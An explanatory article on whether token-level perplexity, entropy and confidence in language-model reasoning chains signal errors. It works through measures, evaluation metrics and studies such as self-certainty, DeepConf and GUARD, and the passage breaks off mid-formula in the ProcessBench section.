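# Perplexity and correctness in model reasoning: whether errors show up as rising token uncertainty

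## What per-token perplexity measures in a reasoning chain

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, often thousands of words, before it gives an answer. The full text of one attempt is called a chain of thought, or chain. Writing chains makes models much better at mathematics and similar tasks, but the chains also contain mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, misread conditions and invented facts. Finding these mistakes usually takes a person, a second model or an answer key. The model's own probabilities might make them easier to find. At every point in the chain, the model computes how likely each possible next word is. If mistakes tend to occur where the chosen word has a low probability or the probability is spread across many words, anyone who can read the probabilities could flag bad reasoning without those other checks.

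Researchers disagree about whether token uncertainty rises when a model makes a reasoning error. Some find more uncertainty in wrong chains than in right ones. Others attribute most of that difference to the length of wrong chains and the amount of hesitation in them, and still others point to errors in which the model gave every word a probability close to 1. Much of the disagreement comes from which measure researchers compute and which chains they compare, so the definitions matter more than usual here.

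Most of the evidence comes from open models because the measurements require a probability for every token of the chain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey, classifies methods by the access they require, using "black-box" for those that need only the text and "gray-box" for those that also need token probabilities.

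### From next-token probabilities to a chain

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a language model as one that assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, models work with tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. To write a chain, the model takes in the question and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat with the lengthened text until the software draws a token that marks the end.

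Mallappa (2026) points out in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* that two chains for the same question can reach different answers because their tokens are drawn at random. Many systems make use of this by sampling several chains and returning the most frequent answer, which is called a majority vote.

The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the chain,

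$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

In this formula, a probability of 0.98 for "56" means that "56" is a very likely continuation of the preceding text, not that it is true. If that text contains a mistake, the probability is conditional on the mistake too, so a token that follows correctly from a false line can still have a high probability.

The random draw usually favors likely tokens. Mallappa's experiments, for instance, used a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the distribution before the draw, and nucleus sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the probability. A chain therefore consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave high probability, so its perplexity is almost guaranteed to be low, whether or not the reasoning is good.

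### Four numbers for one token

The simplest measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote:

$$s_t = -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 has 3.0. Logarithms turn the long product above into a sum. They also prevent the rounding to zero that can happen when a computer multiplies thousands of numbers below 1.

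Per-token perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a stretch of text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model was completely certain at every token. A perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, including *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025), which calls surprisal self-information. This doesn't change the perplexity, because the base of the exponential changes too. Other papers report the inverse of perplexity. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses "response probability", the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals 1/PPL. Both forms need the division by $T$. Without it, long chains would look improbable just for being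 long, because each extra token can only lower the chain's probability.

Token entropy describes the whole distribution at one position and ignores which token the model went on to write:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_t(j)\,\ln p_t(j),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads.

Token confidence, in the form that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, gave it, looks only at the $k$ most likely candidates:

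$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_t^{(j)}.$$

A high value of this negative average log-probability means certainty. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the other $k-1$ have almost none, so their logarithms are very negative and the minus sign makes the result large and positive. Mallappa uses $k = 20$. Self-certainty, an earlier measure from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), does the same over the entire vocabulary.

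A toy example shows how poorly token uncertainty can track correctness. Suppose the model chooses among only four tokens at each position. After "7 × 8 =", it gives "56" a probability of 0.90, "54" 0.06, "63" 0.03 and "48" 0.01. At the start of a sentence elsewhere in the chain, it gives "So" and "Thus" 0.499 each and two other words 0.001 each, although either "So" or "Thus" would fit.

| Position | Token written | Surprisal | Perplexity of that token | Token entropy | Token confidence ($k=4$) |
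|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "7 × 8 =" | 56 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 2.76 |
| After "7 × 8 =" | 54 | 2.81 | 16.7 | 0.41 | 2.76 |
| Start of a sentence | So | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 3.80 |

In the first two rows, surprisal separates the right product from the wrong one, while entropy and token confidence are identical because they depend on the distribution over candidates, not on which one was chosen. In the third row, the start of the sentence is more uncertain than the product's position by entropy but more certain by token confidence. The token confidence formula gives the two negligible candidates the same weight as the two likely ones, which raises the figure. The uncertainty at the start of the sentence is harmless, because "So" and "Thus" are equally good.

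If the software samples tokens from the model's unmodified distribution, the expected surprisal at each position equals the entropy there, so average surprisal and average entropy are close over a long chain. The two differ most at individual tokens, which is where errors occur.

The choice of measure also affects results in practice. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses from five open models with several such measures. For three of the models, token confidence separated correct from incorrect responses to the same question better than entropy or the log-probability of the top candidate. Those two measures did about as well as chance or worse for those models.

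### Reference text and the model's own output

Perplexity began as a way to grade language models, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the standard measure. Evaluators run the model over a human-written text that it never saw in training and compute the perplexity of the actual words. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* give the same formula, with the remark that lower is better. Because the text supplies the correct next word at each step, a confident mistake raises perplexity. If the model put 0.99 on a word that does not come next, the word that does had at most 0.01, and its surprisal is at least 4.6.

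In a reasoning chain, perplexity is computed on the tokens the model itself produced, with no answer key to compare them against. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong token and writes it, the surprisal is about 0.01 nats, the same as for a correct token with that probability.

A small calculation makes the contrast plain. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that answers two-way questions, is right a share $a$ of the time, and always gives probability $1-\gamma$ to the answer it prefers. Its log-perplexity on the answer key is

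$$-a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma.$$

Take a model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. Its perplexity on the key is 1.38. Now raise its confidence to 99% and leave its accuracy alone, so that it becomes overconfident. The perplexity on the key gets worse, rising to 1.60. But the perplexity of the answers it actually gives improves from 1.11 to 1.01, and accuracy does not enter that second pair of numbers at all: they would be the same for a model that was right half the time. (Veličković and colleagues also prove a theorem about low perplexity for wrong outputs.)

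The dispute about reasoning chains concerns perplexity measured on the model's own output. Unlike perplexity on reference text, this measure has no built-in penalty for confident error, so any link between it and error has to be established empirically. People often trust it because of how perplexity is regarded as a measure on reference text.

### What an average hides

Imagine a chain of 1,000 tokens. The model gave 999 of them a probability of 0.99 and one of them, somewhere in the middle, a probability of 0.05. The average surprisal is

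$$\frac{999 \times 0.01005 + 2.996}{1000} = 0.01304,$$

and the perplexity is about 1.013. Had the doubtful token also had a probability of 0.99, the perplexity would be 1.010. One wrong digit is enough to ruin a calculation, and a twenty-to-one long shot in the place of that digit moves the score by 0.003.

Fu and colleagues object that averaging over a whole chain hides a few bad stretches among many confident tokens. They propose more local scores, which their filtering method DeepConf uses. Two of these scores use a sliding window, which gives each position the average over the last $n$ tokens. The "lowest group confidence" of a chain is the average in its worst window, and a gentler version averages the worst tenth of the windows. "Tail confidence" averages a fixed number of tokens at the end of the chain, on the grounds that the conclusion matters most. Fu and colleagues apply these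 operations to token confidence, but they also work on surprisal, and on the imaginary chain they give the following.

| What enters the score | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 tokens | 1.013 |
| The last 100 tokens | 1.010 |
| The worst tenth of the 20-token windows | 1.04 |
| The worst 20-token window | 1.17 |
| The single worst token | 20 |

A doubtful token stands out more when the score covers fewer tokens. But scoring a chain by its single worst token would work poorly, because real chains have many places like the "So" or "Thus" above, where a low probability doesn't indicate an error. Averaging over a window is a compromise, and a longer window dilutes the doubtful token more. Fu and colleagues use windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so their scores can detect a long uncertain passage but are unlikely to detect one wrong digit. When a chain is shorter than the window, the worst-window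 score is the average over the whole chain. Mallappa found this to be common with a small model, where 44% of the finished chains on a set of competition problems and 75% on a set of grade-school problems were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

Developers train reward models to grade reasoning chains. As *Scalable Best-of-N Selection* notes, these models usually give a chain the score of its lowest-rated step, because one bad step can invalidate an argument. That rating is meant to measure quality, whereas the lowest stretch of token confidence only marks where the next token was hardest to predict.

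A token's predictability depends on more than whether it is correct. In all five models that Zhou and colleagues examined, digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had higher average certainty than ordinary words. When a word takes several tokens, the later pieces had higher certainty than the first, presumably because the first piece largely determines the word. A chain's average certainty therefore depends partly on its mix of algebra and prose. Error detection is also complicated because arithmetic slips occur in digits, and models are already more certain than average about digits.

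### Token, step and answer

"The model was wrong" can refer to a token, a step or a final answer, but the model assigns probabilities only to tokens. Some tokens are clearly wrong, like the "54" after "7 × 8 =", but most are neither right nor wrong on their own. The sentence "every prime number is odd" is false, for example, but no single word in it is the mistake. People therefore usually judge reasoning by the step, meaning a line of calculation or a single inference. Giving a step an uncertainty score requires deciding where it begins and ends, then taking the average or minimum of its token probabilities.

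Most studies check correctness at the level of the final answer, which is the easiest level to check. In Mallappa's procedure, which is typical, a program reads the answer after the model's reasoning, compares it with the reference, and labels the whole chain right or wrong. This label is objective and easy to produce, but it gives little information about the steps.

A reasoning chain can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Errors can cancel, as when a chain computes 17 × 6 by writing 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 48, then 60 + 48 = 102. The second product should be 42, and 60 + 48 is 108, but 102 is the correct answer. The model may also correct a mistake later or abandon the approach that contains it. On a multiple-choice question, it may guess the right option. Kang and colleagues list a related fault, logical inconsistency, as a type of hallucination. It occurs when steps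 contradict one another or the final answer contradicts the steps before it.

A chain of eighty sound steps and one false one usually gets the label "wrong", so its confident, correct tokens count as part of a wrong chain. A higher average perplexity in chains with wrong answers therefore doesn't show that perplexity rose at the mistake. It could have risen earlier or later in the chain.

### AUROC and calibration error

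Given a score for each chain and a label for each chain, researchers want one number for how well the two agree. The usual choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Pick one correct and one incorrect chain at random. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks the correct one above the other, with half credit for a tie:

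$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-}),$$

where $S^{+}$ and $S^{-}$ are the scores of the correct and the incorrect chain, and higher means more certain. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For example, suppose three correct chains have perplexities of 1.05, 1.08 and 1.20, and two incorrect chains have perplexities of 1.10 and 1.30. Lower perplexity counts as more certain. There are six ways to pair a correct chain with an incorrect one, and the correct chain has the lower perplexity in every pair except 1.20 against 1.10. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

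AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Calibration is about their values: among all answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{conf}(B_b) - \mathrm{acc}(B_b)\,\bigr|.$$

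*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen bins of equal width, which is a common choice. For a simpler example with two bins, suppose five answers have a confidence of 0.9, five have a confidence of 0.6, and three in each group are right. Accuracy is 0.6 in both bins, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is their average, 0.15.

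Perplexity does not fit naturally into this second formula. A chain with a perplexity of 1.05 has an average token probability of about 0.95, but that does not mean its answer has a 95% chance of being right. Turning perplexity into a confidence requires fitting a conversion on chains already labeled correct or incorrect, and Kang and colleagues describe standard ways to do this.

Well-calibrated confidence does not necessarily rank right answers above wrong ones either. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 on everything, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports real datasets that come close to this, with similar confidence on right and wrong predictions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's verbally stated confidence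 with the agreement among its sampled answers. Their calibration errors were 0.036 and 0.043, a difference within the noise, but agreement had more than twice the resolution, meaning that accuracy differed much more between answers with high and low agreement than between answers with high and low stated confidence. The pooled calibration errors come from different sets of questions for each signal, so the near-tie is only approximate.

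### One question or many

An AUROC also depends on whether the right and wrong responses being compared answer the same question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the first question, nine responses are right and all ten have a score of 1. On the second, one is right and all ten have a score of 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives an AUROC of 0.9, because the score separates the easy question from the hard one. Within either question the AUROC is 0.5, because every response has the same score, so the score can't distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

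Taubenfeld and colleagues make the same point about calibration. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help choose among several answers to the same question because it is the same for all of them.

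They also found the effect in tests on nine models and four sets of questions. After a standard rescaling, the best-calibrated method was asking the model to rate its own answer 0 or 1, which gave a calibration error of 0.005. But it ranked the right response above the wrong one in only 52.2% of pairs from the same question. The inverse of perplexity was the worst calibrated of their four methods, with an error of 0.090, but it ranked 59.0% of the pairs correctly, which is better though still not far above the 50% expected by chance.

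The right comparison depends on the purpose. Perplexity used to flag possible wrong answers across different questions can legitimately reflect difficulty, since hard questions do produce more wrong answers. Choosing among sampled chains, or testing whether errors themselves raise uncertainty, requires comparing chains for the same question. Otherwise, uncertainty that a hard problem causes in every chain, including the correct ones, will be mistaken for a sign of error.

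Comparing chains only within the same question reduces the data, because only questions with both right and wrong chains can supply pairs. Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 200 competition problems, and 31 of the problems had both kinds. Of 300 grade-school problems, 96 did. Within-question results therefore tend to have wide error margins, and they don't cover questions on which every chain goes wrong.

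## The case that errors raise the model's uncertainty

Errors may coincide with uncertainty because the two can have a common cause. While a chain of reasoning follows a derivation like many the model has learned from, one continuation usually fits far better than the others, so the next-token distribution is narrow. Where nothing in the training settles what comes next, the probability spreads over several continuations. Some of these are wrong, and a random draw will sometimes pick one. Chains with wrong answers should then contain stretches of low confidence.

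The argument is strongest in a toy calculation. Suppose that 100 tokens in a chain decide the answer, and that the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at 95 of these positions and 0.6 at the other five. Sampling then produces on average 0.95 errors at the 95 confident positions and 2 at the five uncertain ones, so about two-thirds of the errors occur at the 5% of positions where entropy is high. The remaining errors show up as high surprisal, because the wrong tokens at a confident position share a probability of 0.01 and each therefore has a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats.

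This argument assumes that the high-probability token is correct, and only measurements on real reasoning chains can show how often it is wrong.

A mistake might also keep the model uncertain long after the mistake itself. A wrong value early in a calculation can produce fractions where the problem calls for whole numbers, and the model then has to continue a text unlike the solutions it learned from. That lasting uncertainty could show up in a score averaged over thousands of tokens.

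### Self-certainty, the forerunner

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* tested the idea on finished responses. Best-of-N selection means sampling N responses to a question and keeping one, a choice that developers usually leave to a separately trained reward model. Self-certainty replaces the reward model with a measure of how far the next-token distribution lies from a uniform one, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

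$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\bigl(V\,p_i(j)\bigr).$$

The value is 0 if the distribution is uniform at every position, and it grows as the probability concentrates.

The researchers drew 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to each question in the second-hardest tier of MATH, a set of competition problems. Self-certainty had a roughly bell-shaped distribution among both correct and incorrect responses, with a higher mean for the correct ones, which supports the view that errors raise uncertainty. Perplexity did not clearly separate the two groups, so it may not show what a related measure shows. Responses that contained no answer also had disproportionately good perplexity scores. One likely reason is that a response stuck in a loop continues until it hits the length limit, and repeated text is very easy to predict.

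The same work gives an example of lower self-certainty after an error. Two responses solve the same quadratic equation, the first by factoring and the second with the quadratic formula. The factoring is wrong, and although every later line follows correctly from it, self-certainty is lower on those lines than on the matching lines of the correct response. Perplexity is about the same on both. This is a single example, and self-certainty is higher for the correct response from the first token, before the other response makes its mistake. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of method, since the quadratic formula is a fixed recipe and factoring takes some guesswork.

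On mathematics questions with clear final answers, picking the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of responses, because some wrong responses had very high scores. The researchers therefore combined the two methods in a scheme based on the Borda count, an election rule. They rank the $N$ responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank $r$ $(N-r+1)^p$ votes for its answer. With $p=0$ this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a very large $p$ the top-ranked response's answer wins.

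Suppose six responses, from most to least confident, give the answers 9, 15, 15, 12, 12 and 12. A majority vote returns 12, and picking the most confident response returns 9. With $p=1$, the responses get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in that order, so 15 wins with 9 votes, and the other two answers get 6 each. Agreement among the answers still largely determines the result, but confidence adjusts it. DeepConf works on the same principle.

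### How DeepConf uses confidence

DeepConf starts with token confidence, for which the published code requests the 20 most likely candidates at each position and excludes the entry for the token the model wrote. This score can reflect a widely spread distribution. But because it ignores which token the software drew, an unlikely draw from a narrow distribution can lower it only by affecting later tokens.

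Fu and colleagues then give the chain a single local score, taken from its lowest-confidence window, the lowest tenth of its windows or its tail. The window or tail is usually 2,048 tokens long. They chose these scores after observing that confidence drops sharply in passages with repeated tokens such as "wait" and "however". They say these passages disrupt the reasoning and lead to later errors, but they didn't test that claim separately. The hesitation could equally well follow an error or be unrelated to one.

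The score $C_t$ of each chain $t$ enters a vote. Each candidate answer $a$ receives

$$V(a)=\sum_{t} C_t\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(t)=a],$$

the sum of the scores of all chains that end in that answer. Weighting has little effect by itself. Over 23 combinations of model and problem set, the average accuracy of a plain majority vote was 83.0%, and weighting by confidence in the final 2,048 tokens raised it to 83.2%. The scores probably don't differ enough to matter. If one chain scores 15 and another 17, the second gets only 13% more weight, and a handful of extra chains on the other side cancels it.

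Filtering has a much larger effect. Before the vote, DeepConf ranks the chains for each problem by score and keeps only the top 90% or the top 10%. With 512 chains, the 10% setting keeps about 51.

The voting results are better evidence than the histograms in which Fu and colleagues compare correct and incorrect chains. The histograms pool chains from 30 problems, so some of the separation they show may reflect problem difficulty. Filtering ranks chains within each problem, so a gain from it can't come from easy problems having more confident chains than hard ones.

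### Results in both directions

Fu and colleagues tested five open models from 2025. DeepSeek-8B is a small Qwen3 model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B come from Alibaba, and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B come from OpenAI. Four of the five problem sets come from mathematics competitions. Two are from different years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the other two are from the Brown University Math Olympiad (BRUMO) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The fifth set, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions.

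For each problem, the researchers generated 4,096 complete chains. They drew 512 of these, held the vote, and repeated this 64 times to average out sampling variation. The table shows accuracy for a plain majority vote, followed by a confidence-weighted vote among the 10% of chains with the highest tail confidence.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
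| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 93.3 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 93.2 → 93.3 | 69.6 → 83.9 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 → 86.7 | 82.6 → 75.7 | 80.9 → 81.4 | 60.0 → 63.8 | 63.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3 → 89.4 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 93.3 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 72.2 → 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.7 → 96.7 | 95.3 → 95.9 | 87.3 → 84.6 | 89.9 → 88.2 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 → 97.4 | 97.0 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 89.4 | 92.9 → 88.9 | – |

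Accuracy rose in 16 of the 23 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one. The average rose from 83.0% to 84.5%. The largest gain, 14.3 points for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, is hard to explain unless confident chains were right more often than less confident ones on the same problems. But the filter that raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT, and Qwen3-8B lost almost 7 points on AIME 2025.

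AIME and HMMT have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The large gain on HMMT is about four problems, and the rise to 99.9% is less than one. The 64 repetitions make each figure precise for these problems and chains, but they don't add problems, so a new competition could produce a different pattern of gains and losses.

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to "confidently wrong" cases, in which confidence concentrates on an incorrect answer. A made-up problem shows how this can happen even when the confidence score is generally good. Suppose 300 of 512 chains are right. Another 172 are wrong in scattered ways, and all of them are less confident than any right chain. The remaining 40 share a misreading that makes the problem look routine, so they all reach the same wrong answer with more confidence than any right chain. The score's AUROC on this problem is 172/212,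 or 0.81, which would count as good. A majority vote over all the chains returns the right answer by 300 to 40. The strict filter keeps only the 51 most confident chains, of which 40 are misreadings and 11 are right, so the vote returns the wrong answer.

AUROC counts every pair of one correct and one incorrect chain equally, but a strict filter keeps only the most confident chains. It works only if those chains are correct, however many incorrect ones it removes.

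The starting accuracy also limits how much a filter can help. A majority vote by GPT-OSS-120B already solves about 28 of the 30 HMMT problems, so filtering can correct only about two answers and could make any of the other 28 wrong. DeepSeek-8B fails on about nine, which leaves more room for improvement. Keeping the top 90% of the chains is less risky but also helps less. In a separate test with the lowest-window score on the four mathematics sets, it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.7 points. Keeping the top 10% raised accuracy in 12 of 20 settings, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7.

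### Which part of the chain carries the signal

DeepConf differs from self-certainty mainly in using local scores, so comparing the scores should show whether low confidence in a particular stretch is more informative than the average. Fu and colleagues ran the strict filter with each score on the same 23 combinations.

| Score used to keep the top 10% of chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filter (majority vote) | 83.0% |
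| Average over the first 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| Average over the whole chain | 83.9% |
| Lowest tenth of the 2,048-token windows | 84.0% |
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |
| Last 10% of tokens | 84.6% |

The local scores beat the whole-chain average by less than a point. The average is less reliable in some cases, dropping GPT-OSS-120B to 80.3% on HMMT, but for DeepSeek-8B on the same problems it reaches 84.3%, slightly better than the tail score. These results only modestly support the idea that errors show up as local breakdowns.

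Position in the chain makes a bigger difference. Filtering on the first tenth of the tokens is worse than not filtering. Fu and colleagues explain that early tokens mostly restate the problem and plan an approach. The signal is most useful at the end of a chain, but by then the model has usually settled on an answer or failed to settle on one. Low confidence in the last 2,048 tokens may reflect how a failed attempt ends, perhaps thousands of tokens after the mistake, and doesn't show that confidence fell when the mistake occurred. Mallappa also found that DeepConf's score tracks chain length, which could produce some of the same results even if confidence didn't respond to errors.

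### Stopping chains early

DeepConf can also stop a chain before the model finishes writing it. For each new problem, it first samples 16 complete chains and sets a threshold from their lowest-window scores. At the strict setting, only the best tenth of these chains would pass, so one or two chains determine the threshold. Any later chain stops as soon as the score of its current window falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote or when the total reaches 512 chains.

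On AIME 2025, this reduced the tokens that GPT-OSS-120B generated by 84.7%, from 323 million to 49 million, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Much of the reduction from such methods can come from the agreement rule. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping unconfident chains cut the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million, and also stopping once the answers agreed cut it to 66 million. For DeepSeek-8B on the same problems, the confidence rule removed more tokens than the agreement rule did. It cut the total from 355 million to 151 million, and the agreement rule then cut it to 78 million.

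Matching the full vote's accuracy with less computation is weak evidence that uncertainty marks error. Fu and colleagues point out that majority votes often stop improving as the number of chains grows. A random tenth of the chains would therefore often give nearly the same answers as all 512. Stronger evidence comes from cases where discarding unconfident chains beat the full vote. For example, it raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 86.7% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell in other cases, such as Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, where it dropped from 82.5% to 78.1%.

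### Where the error enters

Voting compares finished chains, so it can't show whether uncertainty rises at the mistake itself. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mistakes inside the chains. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote chains for problems from AIME and the American Mathematics Competitions, and the researchers split each chain into segments at its blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model from Google, judged every segment, and people checked its judgments.

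A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that kept the chain from reaching the right answer. Errors that the model later corrected didn't count. The judge assessed each segment in light of the ones before it, so a segment that followed correctly from an earlier mistake didn't count either. This explains why 43.5% of the chains had exactly one invalid segment, even though everything built on that segment was also unsound. Zhu and colleagues call the transition from a valid segment to an invalid one a failure onset.

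They then averaged token entropy over each segment and aligned the chains at their failure onsets. Mean entropy jumped at the onset relative to the surrounding segments. This is the most direct support for the view that errors raise uncertainty, because the rise occurs at the step that went wrong. Across all segments, valid ones clustered at low entropy, while invalid ones had a significantly higher mean (p < 0.001) and a long tail of very uncertain cases.

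More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the chain. They appear this early partly because wrong chains are long. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong chains continue long after the error and have many more segments than correct ones, with most of the extra text looking reasonable line by line. An error in segment 10 of a 60-segment chain is 17% of the way through, but the same error would be at 40% if the model had stopped at segment 25. The 85% figure shows that most of the text in a wrong chain comes after the mistake, but it doesn't show that the opening steps of a solution are the hardest.

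This long remainder complicates the explanation for DeepConf's results. Zhu and colleagues describe a brief spike in uncertainty at the onset of an error and otherwise stable uncertainty, although they also report raised entropy in later invalid segments. A brief spike would nearly vanish in a window of 2,048 tokens, and if most errors occur early, confidence near the end of the chain can only reflect their consequences. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results can be right, but they describe different signals. DeepConf's tail score seems to respond to something that builds up over a failed attempt, while Zhu and colleagues measured a change at the point where the attempt goes wrong.

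### Recovering from the last valid step

To find out whether a failed chain could have succeeded, Zhu and colleagues sampled several new continuations from the last valid segment before the onset. In more than 20% of the failed chains, at least one reached the right answer.

The toy calculation at the start fits these chains well. The model divided its probability between right and wrong continuations of the same text and happened to sample a wrong one, so we would expect high entropy at that point. In the rest, up to four-fifths of the failures, no sampled continuation succeeded. Some might have succeeded with more attempts. In others, the model may have lacked the necessary knowledge or given nearly all its probability to a wrong approach. The argument doesn't guarantee high entropy in that last case.

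Zhu and colleagues then built GUARD, an intervention that uses entropy to decide when a model should reconsider. It checks the first token after a blank line or similar break. If the entropy there exceeds 90% of the values so far in the chain, GUARD generates three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. One continues as normal, another begins with "Wait," and the third with "Let me reconsider:". In the last fifth of the token budget, a separate rule ends the reasoning as soon as the model is about to write "Wait".

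Over eight sets of problems, GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 59.8%. GUARD also has a rule that cuts off late hesitation without using entropy. With that rule removed, accuracy was 53.0%, so entropy-triggered branching alone added 1.7 points, and most of the improvement depends on the late rule. The published tests vary the entropy threshold but don't try branching at random breaks, which would show whether the timing matters.

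In all three worked cases that accompany GUARD, the reasoning was sound when entropy spiked. In one, a model correctly computes a wavelength of 4.49 cm for the radiation a hydrogen atom emits when its electron drops from level 100 to level 99. Entropy spikes as the model begins to comment on the result, and without intervention the model uses the rest of its budget looking for a mistake that isn't there. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such spikes are, but they do show that a spike can accompany doubt about a correct step.

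### What a difference in means shows

A p-value below 0.001 means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. It doesn't say how large the difference is, and with enough segments even a tiny difference is significant. Detection depends on how far the two distributions overlap. A common measure of this is Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation. If both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, AUROC follows directly from it:

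$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If invalid segments had an average entropy half a standard deviation above that of valid ones ($d=0.5$), a test on a thousand segments of each kind would give a p-value far below 0.001, but the AUROC would be only 0.64. In a chain of 80 segments with one invalid segment, an alarm set at a level that 10% of valid segments exceed would catch the error 22% of the time and raise about eight false alarms per chain. Fewer than 3% of the segments it flagged would be wrong.

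These numbers are invented, and the real distributions have long tails, so a detector might do better on the most extreme cases. But Zhu and colleagues report a gap between averages, not how often entropy picks out the wrong segment. Averaging chains aligned at the onset can also produce a spike when only some of them have one. Their result makes it likely that entropy rises at errors on average, in this model and on these problems, but it doesn't show whether anyone could use entropy to find a given error.

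The setup raises two further doubts. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small even for an open model, and its mistakes may come from confusion more often than a larger model's do. Also, most of the labels come from another model, Gemini. If Gemini was more likely to mark hesitantly worded segments invalid, that would partly explain why the labels and the entropy agree. The human checks reduce this risk, but Zhu and colleagues list the reliance on an outside judge as a limitation.

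### Correct and incorrect steps on ProcessBench

ProcessBench is a collection of solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the first wrong step. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) used about 2,500 of its problems, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, with solutions of four to six steps on average. They compared correct steps with first incorrect steps and left out everything after the first mistake, so that earlier errors couldn't affect the measurement.

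The entropy they measured is not the entropy of the tokens in the step. After each step, they appended a phrase that announces the final answer, followed by the reference answer itself. They had a model compute its next-token distribution at each token of that answer and averaged the entropies:

$$H_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H\bigl(z_k \mid x, y_{\le t}, z_{<k}\bigr),$$

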